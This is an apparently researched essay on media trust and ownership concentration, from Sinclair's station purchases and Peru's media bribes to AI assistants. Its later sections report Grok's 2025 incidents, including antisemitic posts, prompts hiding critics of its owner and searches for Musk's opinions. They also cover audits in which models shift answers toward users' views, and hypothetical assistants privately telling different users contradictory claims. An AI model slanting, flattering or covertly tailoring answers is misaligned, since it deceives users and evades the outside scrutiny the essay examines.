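The rise in 2026 came mainly from Republicans, whose trust went from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' trust fell from 51% to 50%. The overall rise of five points could partly be chance. The 2025 poll had a margin of error of four points, and if the 2026 poll's was similar, the rise is not statistically significant.

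The long decline in trust is hard to blame on the growing number of channels, because the timing does not fit well. About 69% of Americans already had cable by 1996, yet more than half still trusted the media at the end of that decade. Trust then fell by 17 points between 2018 and 2025, long after most people had access to more news than they could watch.

Party politics explains some of the changes better. Fischer links Donald Trump's election in 2016 to a record gap in trust between the parties. Democrats' trust reached 76% in 2018, compared with 45% nationally, although Democrats and Republicans could watch the same channels. Republicans' trust nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026 without any comparable change in what they could watch.

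Americans have also lost confidence in many institutions besides the news media. Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, reports that average confidence in national institutions was below 30% for the fifth year in a row. Extra television channels are unlikely to be the only cause of this decline, though hostile coverage on some of them may have contributed.

More choice could still have lowered the Gallup figure in another way. In 1972 a person asked about "the mass media" would probably have thought of the three networks and a local newspaper. Today a Fox News viewer may trust Fox News, distrust everything else and answer "not very much". If enough people do this, measured trust in the media can be low even though nearly everyone trusts some part of it. This is still a loss for social trust, since people who each trust a different channel have no trusted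 source in common.

High trust isn't always a good sign. Viewers in 1972 had few other broadcasters to check the networks against, so some of their trust may have come from never having seen a story told differently.

### Sinclair's purchase of 14 stations

Many Americans get local news from stations owned by a large company based elsewhere. One such company, Sinclair Broadcast Group, has produced "must-run" segments centrally and required its stations to include them in their newscasts. In the summer of 2017, Sinclair bought 14 stations from a smaller company, the Bonten Group, which let researchers study what changes when a station gets a new owner.

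Martin and McCrain, in *Local News and National Politics* (2019), compared the news on these stations before and after the sale with the news on rival stations in the same areas. They used transcripts of about 7.4 million segments and audience figures for 743 stations, according to their summary for LSE (2019). Any change in coverage caused by a hurricane or a local election would have appeared on the rival stations too.

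After Sinclair bought the stations, national politics took up about three percentage points more of their news, an increase of roughly 25% over the average level. Most of this came at the expense of local politics. A measure of political slant based on wording also moved to the right. The stations lost a small number of viewers relative to their rivals, so Sinclair does not seem to have been giving the audience what it already wanted. Martin draws this conclusion in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*, saying that owners' preferences influence content.

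Sinclair's purchases also seem to have affected people who didn't watch its stations. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, found that stations covered less local crime after Sinclair bought them, and that this affected how local police departments behaved. But a study of one owner can't show whether other large owners would do the same.

### Three large owners compared

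Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, the three largest owners of American television stations, together control about 40% of the stations that produce news. At least one of them operates in more than 80% of television markets (areas served by the same group of stations). In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) studied more than 200 stations that the three companies bought between 2010 and 2020.

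Because the purchases happened at different times, the researchers could compare changes at each station after its sale with changes at stations that had not been sold. In their strictest test, they compared only stations in the same market. They measured local coverage by counting mentions of local places, which averaged about 15 per newscast.

| New owner | Mentions of local places | Advertising during local news (same-market test) | News audience |
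|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | down about 10% | up 6.3% | no clear change |
| Nexstar | up about 7% to 9% | up 3.9% | perhaps a small rise |
| Gray | no clear change | little change | no clear change |

Coverage of local politicians changed even more, falling under Sinclair and rising under Nexstar by 20% to 40% of the average. Sinclair's cuts to local coverage grew to about 18% by the third year. The owners still differed when the researchers compared stations in the same market, so the companies' choice of where to buy does not explain the differences.

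The study describes longer advertising breaks as a consistent effect of large owners, but the evidence for Gray is weak. Gray's stations ran more advertising after a sale, but other stations in the same markets apparently did too. An earlier version by Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) reported no advertising effect for Gray. For Sinclair and Nexstar, the increase is almost one extra advertisement per half hour of news.

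A large company has financial reasons both to show more national news and to invest in local news. If it owns 100 stations, it can save money by showing one report about Washington on all of them, which it can't do with a report about one town's school board. But it can also afford to invest in local reporting that attracts loyal viewers, and then sell more advertising. Martin and colleagues think Sinclair's political aims may explain why it chose national news. Its executives donate mostly to Republicans, and a family with openly conservative views controls the company. Nexstar has no controlling family, and its political fund divides its donations evenly between the parties.

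But an owner's politics do not always influence the news. Martin and Yurukoglu cite research on American newspapers which found that the owner's party was not an important cause of a paper's slant. The comparison of the three television companies counted places and politicians but did not measure slant, so it can't show whether Nexstar or Gray moved their stations' coverage left or right.

Viewers barely reacted to any of the three owners. For Sinclair, the researchers could rule out an audience loss of more than about 2.7%, so any loss like the one after the 2017 purchase must usually be small. One likely reason is that viewers can hardly tell when a station changes owners, because its presenters, programme times and logo usually stay the same. There must be a limit to what viewers will tolerate, since Venezuelans did react when President Hugo Chávez interrupted their programmes with long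 speeches. But an American owner can change local news considerably before losing many viewers.

### What viewers knew about their representatives

Despite these changes in coverage, Martin and colleagues found no clear overall effect on what people knew about their member of the House of Representatives. They used a survey of about 50,000 voters in each election cycle from 2010 to 2020, which asked whether people had heard of their representative, had an opinion of the representative's work and knew how they would vote.

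Local television teaches people about their representatives. Some congressional districts span two television markets, and stations give more time to a representative whose voters make up more of their audience. Within the same district, people whose stations covered the representative more were more likely to know who that person was.

Competition within each market probably explains the missing effect. Most markets have three or four stations that produce news, and federal rules generally prevented one company from owning more than one of the four most popular. Suppose a market has four equally popular stations and one of them cuts its coverage of local politicians by 40%. The average viewer would see only 10% less of that coverage (0.4 × 0.25), but would see 40% less if one company owned all four stations and made the same cut at each.

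In markets where Sinclair's stations had larger audiences, people knew less about their representative by two of the three measures. This supports the explanation, though the researchers treat it as suggestive. They conclude that governments should keep the limits on local ownership. They expect television mergers to do less harm than newspaper mergers, because most towns have only one or two local papers.

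### What the number of AI systems would change

A society that relied on one AI system would not recreate the network era's shared audience. The networks decided what everyone saw at dinner time, whereas an assistant mostly answers its user's questions. Someone who asks only for recipes and homework help will learn nothing about an election from an assistant, however many assistants the country has.

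A company could change this by having its assistant mention important news without being asked. If the assistant were dominant, it would reach many people who avoid politics, but its owner would choose which news they heard. If there were several assistants, people who found the news annoying could switch to one that left it out, much as entertainment fans switched away from television news when they got cable.

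The television evidence on slant favours having several AI systems. Fox News changed fewer votes in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competing sources weaken one another's influence. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, cable news channels could influence elections much more if fewer companies owned them. But having more AI systems also lets people choose one that agrees with them. Some might choose Grok, for example, because they share the politics of its owner, Elon Musk.

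The number of competitors may matter less than which one people see first. If a lower channel number made people watch more Fox News, a phone maker could probably direct many people to one assistant by installing it as the default. American regulators addressed a similar problem when they approved the merger of the cable company Comcast with NBC Universal. They required Comcast to place independent news channels near its own and its rivals' in the channel list. A similar rule could require phone makers to show several assistants side by side.

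### What a change of owner would mean for AI

The effects of an AI company's growth probably depend on who controls it, as they did with television companies. Sinclair reduced local coverage, while Nexstar, which was about the same size, increased it. A large AI company might likewise pay for good answers in a language with few speakers when a small rival could not afford to, or it might drop that language to save money. Its users would also have no guarantee that a good policy would continue if the company were sold.

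The lack of an effect on political knowledge is weak evidence about the effects of a dominant AI system. Each of the three companies owned many stations across the country, but usually faced several rivals in any one town. An AI company offers much the same assistant everywhere. If most people in every town relied on that assistant, the situation would be closer to one company owning all four local stations, which the television rules were meant to prevent.

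For AI, the useful measure is therefore the number of separately owned assistants each person can realistically use. Separate ownership offers no protection if the same government pays all the owners, as Peru's government did with television owners in the 1990s.

Television viewers' failure to react shows the risk of relying on competition alone. An AI company can change how its assistant talks about a strike or a tax while keeping the assistant's name, voice and appearance. If users don't notice the change, they have no reason to leave, and the company loses nothing by making it.

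### Private answers

A television station broadcasts the same news to all its viewers, so anyone can record it and check what changed. Researchers could count Sinclair's references to local places because transcripts existed for almost every local newscast in the country. An AI assistant's answers are private and can vary with the wording of a question, earlier conversations and what the company knows about the user.

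Researchers can ask an assistant the same questions every week and compare the answers. This would reveal a change that affected everyone, but it might miss one aimed at particular people. For example, a company could have its assistant tell farmers that a candidate's trade policy would raise crop prices and tell shoppers that it would make food cheaper. A television station would have to broadcast both claims to everyone, and a rival or a viewer would soon point out the contradiction.

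One dominant assistant would not guarantee that people share the same facts. Two neighbours who watched the same network in 1970 heard the same report. Neighbours who ask the same assistant about a new road today may get different answers, and each may assume the other got the same one.

Unlike a television viewer, a chatbot user can ask the assistant for its sources or for the best argument on the other side. This helps people who think to ask, but the company may have slanted those answers too, so checking with a separately owned assistant is safer.

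AI assistants would be harder for outsiders to oversee than television was. The Federal Communications Commission requires stations to report every three months on how they have covered local issues. A regulator could ask AI companies for a similar record of changes to their assistants' standing instructions, but it would not show what the assistants told people. Finding that out would require samples of real conversations, which may include users' illnesses, debts and political opinions, so the regulator would have to protect users' privacy from the company's critics and from the government itself.

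## Peru in the 1990s and the price of buying every television channel

In the late 1990s Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly paid judges, politicians and television owners to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power. McMillan and Zoido report in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) that a channel's owner received about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician.

Montesinos needed only some of the judges and politicians to get his way, but he needed every popular channel. This suggests that the more independent sources of information a country has, the more a government must pay to silence them. That holds only if the government must pay each one separately and people can tell which sources are hiding something.

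### What Montesinos paid

Fujimori was a political newcomer when he won the presidency in 1990, and he put Montesinos in charge of the national intelligence service. Peru kept its elections, courts and private media for most of the decade, although Fujimori closed Congress for a time in 1992. The bribery records cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was mainly trying to win Fujimori a third term, which the constitution did not allow.

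Montesinos made the people he bribed sign receipts and contracts, and he filmed many of them taking the money. No court would have enforced these deals, but the tapes gave him leverage over anyone who thought of betraying him, and over Fujimori, who could not safely fire him. He also paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a promise lost the next payment.

| Who | Total per month | Typical payments per month |
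|---|---|---|
| Politicians | under $300,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Judges | about $250,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges |
| Television channels | over $3 million | $1.5 million for the most popular, about $500,000 for each of the next two |

The total for judges is a guess. McMillan and Zoido found receipts for about $100,000 a month and assumed amounts for another 26 judges. The figures for television are probably too low, because the owners got more than cash. The state became Peru's biggest advertiser, and it let media companies settle unpaid taxes by running government advertisements. The owner of one smaller channel fired a popular commentator in return for help with his business and favours from the courts.

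Channel 2 gave Montesinos full control of its news for $500,000 a month. Under the written contract, he could review each day's news programmes before they aired, and the channel could not mention a candidate for president or Congress without his written approval.

### Why television cost more

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so he needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He could ignore the other 52 opposition members. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. More people were willing to take bribes than he needed, so no single judge or politician could ask for much.

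A television owner could ask for far more, because a single channel that refused could show the whole country what the others left out. Buying other channels did not reduce the harm the next owner could do to Montesinos.

The owners were also richer than judges, so small sums would not have tempted them, though their channels were deep in debt. More was also at stake with television, because about 95% of households in Lima had a set, while the leading serious newspaper had some 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million. A broadcast also lets viewers know that everybody else has seen the same report, which matters to someone deciding whether to join a protest that would be pointless to attend alone. We can't tell from the bribes how much each of these reasons added to the price.

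### The channel Montesinos did not buy

Most Peruvians could not afford Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. Montesinos may have thought the channel too small to matter or expected its owners to refuse a bribe.

In September 2000 Montesinos's bookkeeper stole a tape of him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Two opposition politicians obtained it and played it at a press conference. One of them, Luis Iberico, had been a journalist at Channel 9 until Montesinos paid its owner $50,000 to fire him and a colleague. Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down, but they soon broadcast the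 tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

Channel N, which was independent, had once aired an opposition candidate's press conference that no other channel showed, but Montesinos could still boast that the event "never existed". The tape had more effect partly because viewers could see the money change hands. The government was also weaker by then, after two years of slow growth and an election that many people considered rigged.

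Similar evidence did not bring down Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, that same year. An opposition politician released a bodyguard's secret recordings, in which Kuchma ordered officials to harass his opponents. Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, so people had to read the transcripts on the internet. Thousands protested, but he stayed in office.

### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a government can afford to silence the media. In the model, several identical outlets have proof that the government is bad, and voters will remove the government if even one outlet publishes it. The government can offer each outlet money to stay silent, and the outlets that publish share the audience and its revenue equally.

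It might seem enough to repay each outlet for its lost share of the revenue. But buying all the outlets except one would be a waste of money, so a government that pays any of them will pay them all. Each owner therefore expects the others to stay silent, and knows that refusing would leave one outlet alone with the story. As a result, every owner demands the full value of an exclusive. The government buys silence only if:

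n × t × a < r

Here n is the number of independent outlets, a is the revenue from being the only one to publish, and r is what staying in power is worth to the government. The government spends t dollars to give an owner one dollar's worth of benefit.

Suppose an exclusive is worth $2 million and the government would pay up to $6 million to stay in power.

| Media market | Price of silence | Can the government afford it? |
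|---|---|---|
| One outlet | $2 million | Yes |
| Five outlets, five owners | $10 million | No |
| Five outlets, one owner | $2 million | Yes |
| Five outlets, five owners who also want state contracts | $2.5 million | Yes |

Five separate outlets would each demand $2 million to keep quiet, even though each would earn only $400,000 if all five published. A single owner of all five would earn $2 million in total by publishing, so the price of silence falls to $2 million, the same as for one outlet.

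The last row shows that separate owners can still be cheap to silence. Suppose each owner also has a construction firm, and the government can give that firm a road contract worth $2 million in profit at an extra cost of $500,000. Then t is 0.25, and silencing all five costs $2.5 million. Besley and Prat give the example of the carmaker Fiat, which controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003 and could gain from limits on Asian car imports.

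Peru fits the model only in part. Montesinos had to pay several private broadcasters to keep quiet, which was expensive, but he could afford it. According to his bookkeeper, the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000. The model does not explain why he bought almost every channel but not Channel N, because in the model a single honest outlet informs every voter. Channel N could inform every voter only when other people and channels repeated its report.

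Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. They warn that this does not prove concentration keeps leaders in power. A long-serving leader also has more chances to close newspapers or help friends buy them.

### Threats instead of bribes

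A government has to bribe each channel's owner separately, but it can frighten all of them with one threat. Suppose closing one channel hurts the government as much as losing $3 million, through protests and foreign criticism, and scares the other four into silence. The government has then silenced five channels for the equivalent of $3 million, instead of the $10 million it would have spent on bribes, and silencing a sixth might add nothing to that total.

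Peru's government made an example of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, who said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over its news. In 1997 the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press. The government revoked Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, and since foreigners could not own a television channel, a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Crowds protested in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned Peru. Even after the change of control, Montesinos paid the new owners $500,000 a month.

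Venezuela's government used a broadcasting licence in a similar way. *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (Knight and Tribin, 2019) describes how two large private channels softened their criticism of President Hugo Chávez around 2004, one of them after its owner met him. In May 2007 the government let the licence of RCTV, the most popular channel, expire and gave its channel number and transmitters to a pro-government station overnight. Globovisión, the last opposition channel, still gave Chávez's main opponent 64% of its election coverage in 2012, almost the same as in 2006. A pro-government investor bought it in 2013.

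### Whether audiences leave

American viewers barely reacted when large companies bought their local stations. Venezuelans reacted more strongly to the loss of RCTV, probably because the loss was obvious to everyone. In Caracas and Valencia, where people could receive Globovisión without cable, the average household lost 153 minutes of RCTV news a week and made up about half of it by watching 78 more minutes of news on Globovisión, the other opposition channel. Support for Chávez then fell in places that could receive Globovisión compared with places that could not, though the difference faded over time.

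The change was less obvious in Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi owned three of the seven national channels and, as prime minister, had influence over the three public ones. After he returned to office in 2001, news on public television moved to the right. *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) found that some viewers switched programmes in response, which offset only part of the shift in what Italians watched.

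Many Italians who kept watching seem to have believed what they saw. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy moved to digital television, which gave viewers ten times as many free national channels. In the region of Piedmont, western towns switched six months before the 2010 election and eastern towns six months after it. Using this difference in timing, *Telecracy* (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015) estimates that the switch reduced the vote share of the candidate from Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

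These viewers moved to channels showing films, children's programmes and other entertainment. They saw less slanted news as a result, though they had not been looking for better news. Everyone had known for years who controlled the old channels. If viewers had fully allowed for the slant, seeing less of it should not have changed their votes.

People may also not use an honest source when they have one. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in China free access to the uncensored internet, and found that access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. Temporary encouragement did, and the students kept reading after it ended.

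### When AI competition makes capture harder

Suppose a minister wants every AI assistant to avoid a corruption story. Competition could help, as it does in the model, because one assistant that answers honestly can expose the others. The price of each company's silence depends on how many customers it could win by answering. If 100,000 people switched to the honest assistant at $20 a month, answering would be worth $24 million a year. If only 1,000 switched, it would be worth $240,000, and a government contract could easily be worth more. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to write code may not switch over its silence about a minister.

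The government may also need to silence fewer AI assistants than are on sale. In one version of Besley and Prat's model, media outlets differ in their ability to investigate, and the government pays only those that find the evidence. If only two AI systems can find suspicious payments in a million pages of public accounts, the government needs to silence only the two companies that make them, even if people can choose among ten assistants.

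Competition among AI companies protects people much less when the government wants a task done than when it wants a fact hidden. A government that wants to search citizens' messages for signs of a planned strike needs only one capable system. If one company refuses, the government can ask another, much as Montesinos could pass over an honest judge. Having more companies makes it more likely that one will agree.

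Users also need to know when an assistant is hiding something. If one assistant refuses to discuss the minister and another answers in full, anyone who tries both will see the difference. An answer that leaves out one important payment is much harder to spot. Even an honest answer is private, so someone who learns of the bribe from a chatbot does not know whether anyone else has heard about it. Peruvians who watched the Kouri tape on a screen in the street could see that others were watching too.

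The argument for competition fails if all the rivals depend on one supplier. If ten assistants run on the same company's cloud, the government only has to press that company to cut off any assistant whose maker disobeys. Control of a single chip supplier would work more slowly, since AI companies could keep using the chips they already had. Governments can also threaten AI companies directly, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. A single law can forbid all assistants to discuss a subject, however many companies make them.

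A foreign assistant, or an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, might still answer. Like Channel N, it would reach so few people directly that most of the public would learn what it revealed only if someone passed it on.

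## Grok and its owner

A government that wants to control a private company's AI system has to pay or threaten the owner, but the owner can change the system directly. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changed the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, several times. Grok's answers to many political questions became more conservative, and for a few hours it posted praise of Hitler.

Users noticed the strangest results almost at once, but the gradual shift took months to measure. Anyone who disliked Grok's answers could use another chatbot, though the same freedom lets people pick an assistant that shares their politics.

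### The incidents of 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app and in public posts on X, the social network Musk owns. xAI can change these answers quickly and cheaply by rewriting Grok's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X. They found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it without Musk's involvement and that the company had removed it, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

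In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. Musk had promoted this unfounded claim. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political topic, IT-Online reports. Neowin notes that xAI did not name the person. The person had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

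Musk announced the next changes himself. In June, after Grok answered that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a correction. When Grok listed misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would fix the answer by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", which matches Musk's view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In early July, xAI instructed Grok to treat media opinions as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

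On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Experts Czopek interviewed gave a broader explanation, which included Grok's training on posts from X.

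xAI released Grok 4 the next day, and users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking which side it supported, Israel or Palestine. It searched Musk's posts and answered "Israel". The news agency AFP saw it do the same when asked whether people should colonise Mars, according to SpaceDaily. The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion and free speech, but not on the best type of mango.

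### Which changes were deliberate

| Date | What Grok did | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Left out sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee wrote the instruction, and xAI disowned it |
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" | Someone wrote the instruction, but xAI has not given a name or motive |
| July 2025 | Gave more conservative answers | xAI changed the instructions after Musk's public complaints |
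| 8 July 2025 | Posted praise of Hitler | xAI says it restored old instructions by accident, and nothing shows that it wanted these posts |
| July 2025 | Searched for Musk's opinions | Probably unintended |

A New York Times test gives the best evidence of deliberate steering. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the prompts, more than the model's training, caused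 the shift.

The answers that moved left suggest that an owner can't precisely control a model through its prompt. According to Maginative, Musk wrote after the Hitler posts that several hours of work on the prompt had not solved the problem, and he blamed the underlying model.

Nobody seems to have instructed Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions. Willison read its prompt and found no such instruction. His best guess was that the model often checked Musk's views when asked for its own because it had learned that Musk owned xAI. When he asked which side "one" should support, instead of which side Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments. xAI later gave much the same explanation and instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis. An AI system can therefore favour its owner's views even if the owner never asked for this, and an inspector who read only its instructions would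 miss it.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk presented as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers left-wing. Grok writes some of the articles and adapts others from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Reviewers found that some articles promoted Musk's views or treated conspiracy theories as credible, while others were almost identical to Wikipedia's.

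American visits to Grokipedia fell from more than 460,000 on the day after its launch to about 35,000 a day two weeks later. But in January 2026 The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited Grokipedia, and The Verge reported that Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used it for some obscure questions. Because these competing systems shared a source with Grok, someone who left Grok to avoid Musk's influence could still encounter it in a rival's answers. That risk may have fallen since February, when Grokipedia became much less visible in Google's search results.

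### An audit of six assistants

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers to test whether assistants adapt their answers to each user's politics. In each conversation, an imaginary user revealed an opinion on a subject through small talk, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a clear answer.

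Two language models scored the answers. An answer that gave both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest average score among five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| Model | Answers that took a position on abortion | Average position, by kind of user |
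|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 0% | none |

GPT firmly supported legal abortion with strongly liberal users and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Grok's positions were conservative on average, especially with conservative users. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but 3% of those to everyone else, although Anthropic says it wants to treat both sides evenly. Some of the positions Claude took favoured legal abortion and some opposed it.

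All six models shifted towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They can evidently adapt to any user, so Timoneda concludes that their developers chose to restrain them on abortion.

On settled questions, the models mostly gave everyone the same answer. All of them condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. Answers on climate change were scored on a scale where 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 with strong sceptics. Gemma also kept to the science but avoided answering sceptics about half the time. Grok averaged 9.6 with no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics described warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. But it averaged only 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the science, so users' scepticism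 explains only part of the drop.

After the abortion questions, the imaginary user asked about gun control, which had not come up before. Only Grok's answers about gun control shifted with the user's views on abortion.

These results may not match what people see in the companies' apps. Timoneda tested GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs, which may leave out some of the apps' instructions. Gemma is a different product from Gemini, the assistant most of Google's users know. Claude and Grok also took so few positions on abortion that their averages on that topic are based on only 65 and 122 answers.

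### How Grok changed between releases

Timoneda had used the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it sided with the user, and its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. In July, Grok 4.3 still sided with conservatives, averaging 0.8 for strongly conservative users, but it no longer sided with liberals. Its answers to them averaged 4.7 at the first question and 3.9 after they had pressed it twice.

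A simple test of bias would not have detected most of this, because both versions looked centrist on average. With refusals counted as 5, they scored 5.1 and 4.7.

Timoneda warns that the data show a change but not its cause. The change fits Musk's public statements, and xAI may have intended it, but it may also be a side effect of other training decisions. It need not have happened between February and July, because more than a year separates Grok 3 (February 2025) from Grok 4.3 (April 2026). Nobody can repeat the first half of the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

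### Who noticed and who left

Users, journalists and independent programmers exposed most of the changes in 2025, and they do not seem to have needed rival companies to do it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that in July xAI credited X's users with helping it find the problem quickly. The same day, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a move to the right and connected it with the new instructions. Outsiders had unusually good evidence, because Grok posted many of its answers publicly, showed some of its reasoning and had a published prompt.

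Rival chatbots were useful mainly for comparison. The Times could say that Grok's business version was fairly neutral because its answers were similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. But outsiders can also detect a change in a chatbot by comparing its current answers with its past ones.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tests a way to detect changes to a model's instructions. An auditor asks the same questions many times on two dates, converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and measures how far apart the two sets are on average. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles answers between the sets. If the real sets differ more than almost all the shuffled ones, the instructions have probably changed. In a trial with Grok 4's prompt, the method detected all 37 altered prompts and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases. But it assumes that the model itself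 stays the same, so an ordinary upgrade could also trigger an alarm. Someone would still have to read the answers to find out whether the change was political.

It is less clear that anyone punished xAI by leaving. After the Hitler posts, the General Services Administration, which buys services for the US government, cancelled a contract to give its staff access to Grok. But that same month the Department of Defense gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and the General Services Administration later made a new agreement with xAI. None of the reports measured whether ordinary users left. Many people also see Grok's posts on X without having chosen Grok as their assistant.

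### If Grok had been the only chatbot

If everyone had relied on Grok, the Hitler posts would have reached many more people. They would probably still have lasted less than a day, because the problem was obvious and people didn't need a rival AI to notice it.

Subtle changes would be more dangerous. A climate sceptic who doubts Grok's answer today can ask ChatGPT or Claude and get an answer close to the scientific consensus. In a society with only Grok, they would have to go back to books, newspapers or scientists.

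A dominant company might be more careful than xAI. Timoneda argues that a partisan answer harms a large developer more, because a system with hundreds of millions of users attracts more scrutiny. But scrutiny works only if outsiders can see what has changed. xAI began publishing its prompts after a public embarrassment, and a company without competitors would risk less by refusing to publish its own. Even published prompts would not have revealed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

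### Whether Americans think chatbots take sides

Musk is not alone in thinking that most chatbots lean left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw this lean in nearly every model on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

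The study measured how people perceived the answers, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if it favours one party's case. But perceptions matter for social trust, since a dominant assistant can be a shared source of facts only while people believe it. Suspicion of left-wing bias is also one reason for the Trump administration's rules against "woke AI".

Grok is the clearest exception to this pattern. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8. The language models that did the scoring gave a deliberately balanced reply about 16, so zero is not really the middle of the scale. Measured from 16, Grok was about as far to the right as Llama, the most liberal model, was to the left. Grok's scores also varied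 much more between scenarios than the other models' scores did.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, found that six chatbots tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. Grok was the only one as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party, as to the Social Democrats. It differed from the others on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

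Competition has so far added one outlier to a group of similar assistants. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the American study, suggests that AI models might compete to offer informed political views, or that a few billionaires might control what people hear. Grok fits both descriptions because it gives conservatives an alternative and its owner decides what that alternative is.

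### Choosing a chatbot by party

There is little direct evidence on whether people choose chatbots for political reasons. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) used chatbots built to lean left or right. In one experiment, people were assigned a chatbot to check facts with, and in another they chose one. The perceived distance between people's own politics and the chatbot's differed greatly between the two experiments, probably because many people who had a choice picked a chatbot closer to their own views.

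Politics does not seem to decide which chatbot most people use. Americans in the 2025 study saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, yet ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot in the country. Most people also use chatbots for many things besides politics. Politics could matter more to their choice if politicians tell their supporters which chatbot to trust.

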